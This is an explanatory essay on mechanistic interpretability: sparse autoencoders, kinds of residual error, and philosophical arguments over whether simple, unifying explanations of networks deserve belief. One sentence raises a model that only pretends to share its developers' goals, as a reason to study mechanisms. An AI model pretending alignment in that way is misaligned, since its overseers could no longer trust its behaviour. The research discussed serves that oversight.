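# Simplicity and elegance in explanations of neural networks, and what to do with the data they leave unexplained

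## What an explanation of a network covers and what it leaves over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the steps by which the trained network translates a sentence or adds two numbers. Those steps are encoded in millions or billions of learned weights, and nobody can work them out just by looking at the weights. Researchers therefore work backwards from the trained network, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe as breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

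An explanation of a network is usually far shorter than the network itself. Researchers who studied a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that it relied on a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. This description replaces thousands of weights, but it does not reproduce everything they do. Whatever an explanation fails to reproduce is its residual. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation's shortness is a reason to believe it, and about what to make of the residual.

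### Activations, features and circuits

A network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Researchers usually treat the activations at one layer as a vector, so the response of a 1,000-neuron layer to the word "Paris" is one point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information between token positions, its multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position, and both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. The residual stream is unrelated to the residual of an explanation.

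A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space. If activations lie further along some direction whenever the text is in French, that direction is a candidate for a "French" feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that pushing the activation along the direction change the network's behaviour in the matching way. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one feature.

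A leading hypothesis about such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues found small trained networks doing this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The overlap causes interference, because a reading of one feature picks up some of the others. Superposition therefore works to the extent that features are rare, which Shi, Li and colleagues illustrate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) with nearly the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes a positive h for the first feature and a negative h for the second is wrong only when both are present, since they then cancel to zero. If each feature is present independently in 1% of inputs, this decoder captures about 99% of the variance of each.

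Researchers often look for features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a weighted sum of activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. In the two-feature case, the best linear readout captures only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while the slightly more sophisticated decoder recovers both almost perfectly.

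Researchers have to interfere with a network to learn what it uses. In ablation, they set a part's activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on another input, and then measure how the output changes. If a model stops continuing repeated phrases after researchers ablate one attention head, that head was contributing to the repetition.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and their connections that carries out one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues the sequence A B C A B with C. An early attention head records at each position which token came before it. At the second B, a later head attends to the position that follows the first B and copies the token there, which is C. Researchers can test such a claim in two ways by ablating, or disabling, parts of the network. Disabling the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and disabling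 everything else should preserve it. According to Barez and colleagues, small circuits rarely pass both tests, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Superposition suggests a way of finding features without knowing in advance what they are. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that does this. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry is a direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, which in slightly simplified symbols is:

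- encoder: h = σ(W(x − b) + c)
- decoder: x̂ = Dh + b
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + S(h)

x is the activation, and h is a much longer list that holds one number per dictionary entry. The columns of D are the entries, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of h to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its number in h and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises a loss with two terms, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty, S, on using many entries. L0 is the number of nonzero values in h, averaged over many activations.

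Versions of the SAE differ mostly in σ and S. The original SAE penalises the sum of the sizes of the numbers in h, because a count of the nonzero numbers has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. That penalty also shrinks the numbers, even for features that are clearly present. The JumpReLU SAE, a later version, penalises the count itself, using a workaround for the zero slope. The Top-k SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest numbers and discards the rest.

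A small case shows the bookkeeping. Let the activation be x = (3, 1, 2), and let the dictionary hold four entries of length one, with the offsets at zero:

- P = (1, 0, 0)
- Q = (0, 0.8, 0.6)
- R = (0, −0.6, 0.8)
- T = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

Suppose the encoder scores each entry by its product with x. The scores are 3 for P, 2 for Q, 1 for R and −1 for T. A Top-k SAE with k = 2 keeps P and Q, and the decoder returns

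x̂ = 3P + 2Q = (3, 1.6, 1.2).

The error vector is x − x̂ = (0, −0.6, 0.8). Its squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the activation's is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, so the reconstruction leaves 1/14 of the activation's squared length unexplained, or about 7%.

The error vector is exactly the dictionary entry R, so adding R with weight 1 would rebuild x perfectly but require a third active entry. If each active entry adds λ to the loss, the loss is 3λ with three entries, 1 + 2λ with two, and 5 + λ with P alone. The two-entry version has the lowest loss when λ is between 1 and 4. Nothing about the network determines λ, so a researcher has to choose it, and that choice determines how much of the activation the SAE will leave unexplained.

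Over a whole dataset, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Subtracting the mean can change the result a lot. If activations at this layer averaged (3, 0, 0), x would differ from the mean by (0, 1, 2), which has a squared length of 5. The same squared error would then be 20% of the total to be explained, up from 7% without subtracting the mean.

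### Three kinds of residual

Whether an explanation with an FVU of 7% is 93% complete depends on what it was meant to explain. The error vector x − x̂ is an activation error, which is the part of the network's activations that the reconstruction misses. Behavioural error is the difference between the output the explanation predicts and the network's actual output. Scope error is the misfit on inputs where nobody has tested the explanation.

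The worked example shows that the size of the activation error does not determine the behavioural error. Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with the direction (0, −0.6, 0.8), and the network answers "yes" if the result exceeds one half. The true activation gives 1, so the network answers "yes", but the reconstruction gives 0, which changes the answer to "no". This layer uses only the 7% that the SAE dropped. Now suppose the later layer uses only the first number of the activation. The crudest reconstruction, 3P by itself, then produces exactly the right answer, even though it leaves 36% of the squared length unexplained.

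Researchers measure the behavioural error of an SAE on a real model by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and running the rest of the network. One common score, loss recovery, places the resulting loss on a scale from 0, the loss with the layer ablated, to 1, the loss of the untouched network (lower loss means better prediction of text). If the untouched loss is 2.0, the ablated loss 10.0 and the loss with reconstructions 2.4, loss recovery is 95%. But ablating a whole layer is a very weak baseline, and for a language model a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 could undo a large part of its training. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar result for GPT-4. With reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million entries, its loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

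Some circuit diagrams built from SAE entries include "error nodes", which carry x − x̂ forward alongside the entries. Adding x − x̂ to x̂ gives x, so the network behaves exactly as before and both errors disappear. The explanation still covers no more than it did, because the error nodes hold what Sharkey and colleagues call "everything else". What the nodes contain is an empirical question, and Engels and colleagues find that much of it can be predicted from the activation itself.

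An explanation can score perfectly on both of the other measures and still have scope error. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, as directions 120 degrees apart, and read each one by its product with the activation, with negative values set to zero. If only one feature is present, the reading is exact at any strength. If two are present equally, each reads at half its true value. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as when no features are present, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart. A researcher who tested only inputs with one feature would report no error of any kind, even though the readings are wrong when features occur together.

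Trained SAEs have a similar limit. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good entries for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-format text have them. A low FVU on web text does not reveal this gap. The two-head description of the induction circuit also has a limited scope: it is sufficient for the behaviour in a two-layer attention-only model, but Barez and colleagues say the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Nobody can quantify scope error in advance, because running the missing inputs turns it into measurable activation or behavioural error.

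Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, so a claim of faithfulness needs to state which inputs and interventions it covers. Shi and colleagues add that a substitute can preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing its computation. They reserve the strongest claims for explanations that correctly predict the results of interventions that were not used to fit them.

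### Parsimony, description length, unification and elegance

"Simple", like "unexplained", is ambiguous. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes several measures the word can refer to and notes that they may rank explanations differently. Parsimony counts the entities an explanation posits. Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed code. Unification is the degree to which one explanation accounts for many observations together, beyond accounting for each one separately. Elegance, or how attractive an explanation feels, often accompanies these properties but is a different kind of thing.

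A hypothetical model writes half its documents in British spelling and half in American. Researchers track ten words, including "colour" and "centre", at a layer of 1,024 neurons. One explanation is that a single dialect feature, a direction involving all the neurons, sets the spelling of every word. Another is that ten separate neurons each set the spelling of one word, independently and with even odds of British or American.

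| Measure | One dialect feature | Ten separate neurons | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1 entity | 10 entities | Dialect feature |
| Description length | 8,192 bits | 100 bits | Ten neurons |
| Unification | 9 bits per document | 0 bits per document | Dialect feature |
| Elegance | One cause for everything | Every neuron has one plain job | Depends on the reader |

The description lengths depend on what each explanation has to specify. Stating a direction takes one weight per neuron, at perhaps 8 bits each, while naming one neuron out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The unification figures use Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula, which divides the joint probability of the observations by the product of their separate probabilities and takes the logarithm. Both explanations give each word a one-half chance of British spelling. For a document with all ten words in British spelling,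 the dialect feature gives a joint probability of 1/2, and the ten neurons give (1/2)¹⁰. The product of the separate probabilities is (1/2)¹⁰ under both explanations, so the ratio is 2⁹ for the dialect feature and 1 for the neurons.

These rankings are not very stable. If the dialect feature acts through ten word neurons of its own, the explanation posits eleven entities and ranks lower on parsimony, but it unifies exactly as much as before. Description length depends on the code. A researcher who already has an SAE with 16,384 entries, one of which is the dialect direction, can cite that entry in 14 bits. The dialect feature then ranks first on this measure too, although the 14 bits don't include the description of the dictionary. Parsimony and description length can also diverge within an SAE. L0 is a parsimony measure, so it stays the same when a dictionary grows from 16,384 entries to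 16 million with equally many active, but the number of bits needed to name each active entry rises from 14 to about 24.

Unification also carries a risk that the table does not show. The unifying explanation, which uses the dialect feature, rules out any document with "colour" in one line and "center" in the next, so it leaves such documents as a residual. The rival explanation, which uses the ten neurons, allows this combination as readily as any other.

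### The dispute

Suppose that the dialect feature correctly predicts 95 documents in 100 and the other five are mixed. Some researchers would keep the explanation and treat the five as noise, or as details to be explained later, because they see simplicity as a guide to truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this view when they count simplicity and unification among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Others think that neat explanations mislead. Training selects weights for performance, whether or not people can summarise them, and the five documents may be signs of a different mechanism that researchers have overlooked because they prefer neat explanations. A third view is that simplicity counts only when it is weighed against misfit on the same scale. If both are measured in bits, one can compare the bits saved by the shorter explanation with the bits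 needed to list its exceptions. The disagreement is partly philosophical, but much of it depends on facts about networks, such as whether the residual has structure and whether a network actually uses one mechanism where a neat explanation posits one.

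## The case for preferring simple and unifying explanations

For every network, the full record of the multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output is an explanation that leaves no residual. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". It is accurate, causal and testable, and if fit were the only standard, no further research would be needed. But it compresses nothing, so reading it doesn't help anyone understand the network any better.

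So something besides fit has to count, and simplicity could count for two different reasons. Alan Baker's article *Simplicity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the principle that it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory from the principle that it is rational to believe it. The first is easy to defend, because short explanations are easier to remember, teach and apply. The second needs an argument that simple explanations are more often true. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth as an ultimate principle, and that no deeper argument is available. Most of the case for simple explanations of networks is less absolute, and rests on a fact about probability, a claim about unification, and a claim about what training produces.

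### Properties that point to truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a property of explanations a virtue if it reliably indicates truth, and a value if researchers prize it. A value may not be a virtue, since a field can prize properties that don't reliably indicate truth. They draw their virtues from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science.

| Account | What makes an explanation better |
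|---|---|
| Bayesian | It gives the observed data a high probability, makes narrow predictions, and was plausible beforehand |
| Kuhnian, after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn | It fits known data, succeeds on new data, contradicts itself nowhere, covers a wide range and is simple |
| Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch | It makes testable predictions and is hard to vary |
| Nomological | It appeals to general laws |

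They treat simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary as the most important of these for choosing between explanations. An explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of log-accuracy minus complexity, so that no small change raises log-accuracy by more than it raises complexity. Their example, adapted from Deutsch, is the seasons. A Greek myth attributes winter to a goddess's sadness while her daughter is away, and other gods could replace her without changing any prediction. In the modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis fixes the timing of the seasons in both hemispheres, and changing the tilt changes the prediction.

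Explanations from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be too easy to vary. Some active entries improve the reconstruction of an activation but barely affect the network's output, so researchers could change them freely without making the explanation a worse account of the network's behaviour. Removing these entries makes the explanation both simpler and harder to vary, which is one reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect the two virtues.

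### Why flexible hypotheses lose

Suppose a measurement on a network has 1,000 possible outcomes. A narrow hypothesis allows ten of them, each with probability 1/10. A flexible hypothesis allows all 1,000, each with probability 1/1,000. If the outcome is one of the ten, it was 100 times as probable under the narrow hypothesis as under the flexible one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a researcher who started at even odds should favour the narrow hypothesis by 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Any of the other 990 outcomes would rule out the narrow hypothesis.

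The flexible hypothesis does worse even without a prior preference for simplicity, because it has to divide a total probability of 1 among more outcomes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, call this property precision and define it as the log-probability that an explanation would, on average, give to the data if it were true. The narrow hypothesis has a precision of −3.3 bits and the flexible one −10.0 bits. The 6.6-bit difference corresponds to the factor of 100.

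A narrow hypothesis gets the full advantage only if someone singled it out before seeing the data. The 1,000 outcomes divide into 100 blocks of ten, and one could write a narrow hypothesis for each block, so that exactly one would fit whatever the result. Suppose a researcher gives the flexible hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 and splits the other half equally among the 100 narrow ones, so that each gets 1/200. After the measurement, the surviving narrow hypothesis has a weight of 1/200 × 1/10, and the flexible one has 1/2 × 1/1,000. Both equal 1/2,000, so the researcher has no reason to prefer the surviving narrow hypothesis to the flexible one. A neat account of a circuit that a researcher wrote after studying the activations is in much the same position until it predicts something new.

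Another way to favor simpler explanations is to give them higher prior probabilities. *Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces this idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who proposed it for equations in 1921. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. For instance, every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a line" can't be more probable than "the curve is a parabola or a line".

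A simplicity prior and the 100-to-1 effect may even favour opposite hypotheses. Specifying ten arbitrary outcomes out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while saying that any of the 1,000 could occur takes very few. A prior that favours short statements would therefore favour the flexible hypothesis, and twelve independent measurements in a row would have to fall among the narrow hypothesis's ten outcomes to offset this. A narrow hypothesis has both advantages only if its predictions follow from something short, such as a rule.

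In other cases the two effects overlap, and a careless researcher can count the same simplicity twice. Suppose the flexible hypothesis has a parameter with 100 possible values, each of which allows a different ten outcomes. Averaging over the values gives the observed outcome a probability of 1/1,000. Choosing the value that fits gives 1/10, and multiplying by the 1/100 chance of that value again gives 1/1,000. A researcher who averages over the values and then also penalizes the hypothesis by a factor of 100 for having the parameter gets 1/100,000, and so favors the narrow hypothesis by 10,000 to 1 instead of the correct 100 to 1.

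### Simplicity as protection against overfitting

A preference for simplicity can also be justified without any prior. *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (Forster and Sober, 1994) starts from the problem of fitting a curve to data. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point, but it then fits the noise as well as the trend and often predicts new points badly. The paper builds on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate predictive accuracy from existing data. His estimate is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve minus the number of adjustable parameters.

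Suppose a curve with two parameters reaches a log-likelihood of −120 and a curve with six reaches −118. The second fits better, but subtracting the number of parameters from each gives estimates of −122 and −124 for new data, so the first should predict better. Researchers who study circuits face a similar problem. If they try many combinations of attention heads on the same 50 prompts and report the best one, they have in effect fitted many parameters to very little data.

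This argument is more modest than Swinburne's. It treats simplicity as a means to accurate prediction. A simple model can predict better than a complex one even when the complex one is true, because a small dataset may not be enough to estimate the extra parameters accurately. Akaike's estimate also concerns new data of the same kind as the old, so it does not protect against scope error.

### When unification is evidence

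Wojtowicz and DeDeo show where unification belongs in a Bayesian calculation. They split the log-probability of an explanation E, given observations x₁ to xₙ, into a sum. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every explanation, it is:

log p(E | x) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + contextual factors

- descriptiveness = Σ log p(xᵢ | E)
- co-explanation = log [ p(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (p(x₁ | E) × … × p(xₙ | E)) ]

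Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each observation by itself, and co-explanation measures how much better it predicts them together. Both come from the likelihood, so they depend on the data. The theoretical values, including simplicity, and the contextual factors, which reflect background knowledge, belong to the prior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same co-explanation formula that produced the figure of 9 bits per document for the dialect feature.

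In that example, both explanations score −10 bits on descriptiveness for a document with all ten words in British spelling, so the totals are −1 for the dialect feature and −10 for the ten neurons. The dialect feature's lead of 9 bits, a factor of 512, is ordinary evidence and doesn't depend on a preference for unifying explanations.

The same calculation can handle exceptions. The strict dialect feature gives a mixed document zero probability, so a single mixed document refutes it. Suppose instead that a dialect governs 95% of documents, and in the other 5% each word is spelled at random. Each uniform document then adds about 8.9 bits of co-explanation, and each mixed one subtracts about 4.3. Over 95 uniform and five mixed documents, this looser explanation scores roughly 826 bits higher than the ten independent neurons. This is a good reason to keep a unifying explanation despite a few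 exceptions, but the exceptions still matter, since a hypothesis that also predicted which documents are mixed would score higher still. The ten fully independent neurons are also a weak alternative, and the margin could be much smaller over a serious one that allowed for some correlation between the words.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use "unification" only for the co-explanation that one should expect if the explanation is true. Researchers can calculate this before they have any data, so it can't be evidence by itself. If documents mixed their spellings freely, almost every one of them would count against the dialect feature. Unification does give an explanation more ways to be wrong. With ten words, researchers can check ten single words and 45 pairs, and a unifying explanation makes a definite prediction about each pair.

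A conspiracy theory is highly unifying because it connects scattered facts through hidden causes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that its believers give co-explanation too much weight relative to simplicity. The theory explains many facts together, but only by positing an elaborate web of causes, which should lower its prior probability. Unification therefore needs simplicity as a check, and the two criteria sometimes favour different explanations. Sober gives the example of a dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. The hypothesis that they do is more unified, because it covers many experiments. The alternative is a set of learned rules about behaviour, each simpler than that hypothesis but specific to one experiment. A similar choice arises between explaining a network by one general algorithm and explaining it by many small rules.

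People's instincts are also an unreliable guide to this balance. In experiments that Wojtowicz and DeDeo review, participants applied a roughly constant penalty to more elaborate explanations of an illness, as a simplicity prior should. But participants in another study tended to reject the more unifying of two explanations. Asked why a woman painted her nails in the shower, they preferred a worry about spilling polish on a rug to an obsessive-compulsive disorder, even though the disorder would also have predicted much else about her. An explanation's appeal may therefore track its probability in some respects but not others.

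### Does training produce simple networks?

The arguments so far apply to any subject, and they don't rule out a very long true explanation of a network. Defenders of simplicity therefore also claim that training tends to produce compressible networks.

Choosing a neuron's weights at random can favour simple functions. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If b, w₁ and w₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings, and there are 16 possible functions from two such inputs to one such output. The two functions that ignore their inputs, "always 0" and "always 1", account for 16 of the 27 settings, or 59%, whereas they would account for only one-eighth if every function were equally common. Eleven other functions come from one setting each, and three never occur, including exclusive-or, which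 outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that deep networks are biased towards simple functions, and that this helps explain why they generalise. If far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, training will probably find a simple function that fits the data.

The counting argument gives only limited support for preferring simple explanations of how a network works. It concerns the function, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies how the network computes that function. In the tiny example, 12 different settings produce "always 0", and in some of them the weights on the inputs are not zero, so the same simple behaviour can have different inner workings. Gradient descent also doesn't draw weights at random, so the argument makes a bias towards simple functions plausible but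 doesn't establish how strong it is in a large language model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead from generalisation. They say a system has structure if the process that generates its observations can be described in fewer bits than the observations themselves. For example, an equation and a starting point can reproduce a long list of an ideal pendulum's positions. Training data come from the world and inherit some of its structure. A network that does well on unseen data must have picked up some of this structure, so it must contain something that can be described more briefly than a case-by-case list of its behaviour. They conclude that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis.

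If the hypothesis holds, an explanation can be right or wrong about the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that an explanation matches those steps. They also accept that a network trained on randomised data may memorise it and never generalise, and that even useful models may memorise some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Generalisation is therefore good evidence that a network has some compressible structure, but not that the structure is a single neat mechanism or covers everything the network does.

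### Whether people could understand the result

Concluding that people can understand a compressible network requires a further conjecture, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", meaning concepts that affect a network's computation but that nobody could translate into human terms.

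Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave both its proof and an exact definition of the class of systems to later work. They claim that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, since researchers can't explain a network to people if most of its concepts are beyond human understanding. That dependence gives researchers a reason to want the principle to be true, and perhaps to act as if it were, but it isn't evidence for the principle.

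Those who seek a full understanding of networks argue that it is worth attempting for practical reasons. Outward behaviour may not distinguish a model that shares its developers' goals from one that is only pretending to, and a good account of the mechanism could. They compare this to replacing scattered print statements with a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding may also remain useful after today's models are replaced. A safety method that seems to work for unknown reasons can fail without warning on a new model, but someone who knows why it works can partly predict when it will fail. They also point to weight-sparse transformers, trained with most weights at zero, as a sign that circuits can become far simpler. Critics reply that capable models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Even a seemingly correct answer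 to a narrow question needs some assurance that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it.

In Baker's terms, this argument supports simplicity as a working principle. It gives researchers a reason to look for short explanations but doesn't establish how much they should believe the ones they find.

### Simple in which language?

The same dialect feature took 8,192 bits to describe in one code and 14 in another, although the network hadn't changed. Critics conclude that simplicity is a property of the notation and can't be evidence about the thing described.

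The objection applies to some of the arguments above more than to others. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that co-explanation also depends on the choice of variables. In the spelling example, researchers could record the first word as British or American and each later word as "same as the first" or "different". For a uniform document, the strict dialect feature then predicts every "same" with certainty, so it scores −1 bit on descriptiveness and 0 on co-explanation. Its 9 bits of co-explanation have moved into descriptiveness, but its total is still −1, and the total for the ten neurons is still −10. The dialect feature therefore keeps its 9-bit advantage in any vocabulary that records the same facts, although whether it counts as "unifying" depends on the vocabulary.

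How simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it. The standard defence of a simplicity prior uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A translator program of fixed length can convert one general-purpose programming language into another, so changing the language changes all complexities by at most a constant. The constant stops mattering with enough data, but it can easily exceed the difference in length between two short explanations of one circuit. A better practical answer is to fix the code in advance and count the dictionary's length as part of the explanation, as description-length methods try to do.

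Counting entities is an even less reliable way to measure simplicity. The result depends on how we divide the world into kinds, as Baker notes, and philosophers disagree over whether to count kinds or individuals. An SAE with 16 million entries posits one kind of thing, directions that are rarely active, and 16 million instances of it. It is about as parsimonious as a theory can be if we count kinds, but extravagant if we count individuals. Extra entities can also make a theory simpler in other ways. By positing Neptune, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. Similarly, adding a feature to a circuit diagram may remove the need for a long list of special cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that parsimony is hard to define, and their rubric treats it as a weak form of simplicity.

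Simplicity for a network and simplicity for a person may also differ. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, remarked that people call simple whatever their habits make easy to understand. The network that adds numbers with a Fourier transform uses a method that is compact for someone who knows the mathematics of waves, but few people would think of adding two numbers that way, and a researcher who looked only for the carrying of digits would have missed it. A zip file is also short, but reading one doesn't help anybody understand the original document. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count only compressions that aid understanding as explanations, which makes explanations more useful to people but also makes the standard depend on human habits.

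Given these difficulties, Sober's view seems the most defensible. He argues that parsimony has no general justification and is reasonable only when facts about the subject make it so. Scientists' attitudes fit this fairly well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* contrasts the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that physicists demand simplicity in their principles, with the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor dangerous in biology. For neural networks, the relevant facts are about training. If training reliably produces simple mechanisms for some kinds of task, simplicity is a good guide for those tasks, but researchers would have to check how far this extends to other kinds.

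### The claim that researchers value simplicity too little

Ayonrinde and Jaburi examined four methods (clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs) and concluded that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Critics of neat explanations usually suspect nearly the opposite, that researchers like them too much.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case is strongest for unification. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and an explanation gets no credit for sharing components with the explanation of a related task. Few general principles predict which circuits a network will contain. SAEs do slightly better, because one dictionary has to represent every activation at a layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They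 give induction heads as an example of what is missing. There is evidence that models reuse these heads in many tasks, so one mechanism helps explain several behaviours.

Some interpretability methods already favour simple explanations. SAE training penalises or limits the number of active entries, circuit researchers may require that every part of a circuit be necessary, and compact proofs favour explanations that reduce the computation needed to verify a guarantee. But the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. Researchers can improve an SAE's fit by enlarging its dictionary or allowing more active entries, often without clear justification, and there is no common standard for judging whether the better fit is worth the added complexity.

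Ayonrinde and Jaburi used their own rubric to make these judgements about what methods reward. They did not survey how researchers choose which findings to pursue or believe. Researchers may favour tidy explanations even when their methods have no good measure of simplicity, so the methods could neglect simplicity while the researchers overvalue it, as critics suspect. An informal taste for neatness may even have more influence when nobody has to state how much an explanation's simplicity should count.

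## The case that neat explanations mislead

Some critics think the search for a short account of a network is misguided from the start. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that current models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. On this view, researchers have assumed, without showing it, that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

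### Complex systems and short explanations

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, less than a kilobyte. Explaining the whole model that way would mean compressing it about a billionfold. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same job. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

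This argument works well against a short explanation that could replace the model, but less well against an explanation of how the model is organised. One sentence can explain how a phone book works without listing any of the numbers, and a language model may likewise store a vast number of facts in a way that is fairly easy to describe. The argument does suggest which networks could have short, complete explanations. The Fourier account of modular addition amounts to a short program that could replace the network. Nobody has written a short program that recognises pedestrians, so a complete explanation of a network that does is probably long.

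Hendrycks and Hiscott also worry that a short explanation will leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. Models need much of their complexity to handle these cases, because no simple rule covers them. An explanation that covers 95% of a model's responses could miss the 5% in which it behaves dangerously. They also describe the field's record as a series of exciting findings that did not last. For instance, researchers spent months studying a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind made SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

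Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute researchers' persistence with mechanistic interpretability partly to taste. They borrow an old division in AI between "neats", who want clean theories, and "scruffies", who accept messy systems that work, and suggest that the field attracts neats. They also cite a 2001 paper in which the statistician Leo Breiman argued that opaque machine learning systems are far more powerful than neat statistical formulas. Neither point settles much, because researchers can be right about a network whatever drew them to the subject, and Breiman's claim, as the article reports it, is about how well opaque systems perform, not whether anyone can explain them afterwards.

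The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott propose leaves more room for simplicity than their article's title suggests. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to make a model more honest, for example. An account in which one such pattern stands for honesty is very neat, so they really object to short explanations at the level of neurons and circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply that a mechanism can exist at any level. Biologists study mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating the smallest parts as the most real, so a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to be reductionist.

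### What the tools can return

Another objection is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe a network's activations only as sums of a few directions. If the network stored information in another form, the SAE would still produce a list of directions, and researchers could still find names for many of them.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, separates the assumptions behind this way of working, starting with two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of their features as directions in activation space; in the strong version, all or nearly all. Smith considers the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show that a network contains nothing else. A further assumption, monosemanticity,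 is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model only if the strong version and monosemanticity both hold.

An SAE's catalogue of features can fit a network's activations perfectly and still miss how the features relate to each other. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week around a circle, in order, so that it can get from Friday to Sunday by moving two steps. An SAE could learn seven entries, one for each day. Each entry would have an obvious name and the reconstruction would have no error, but no entry would contain the order of the days, because the order lies in the angles between entries.

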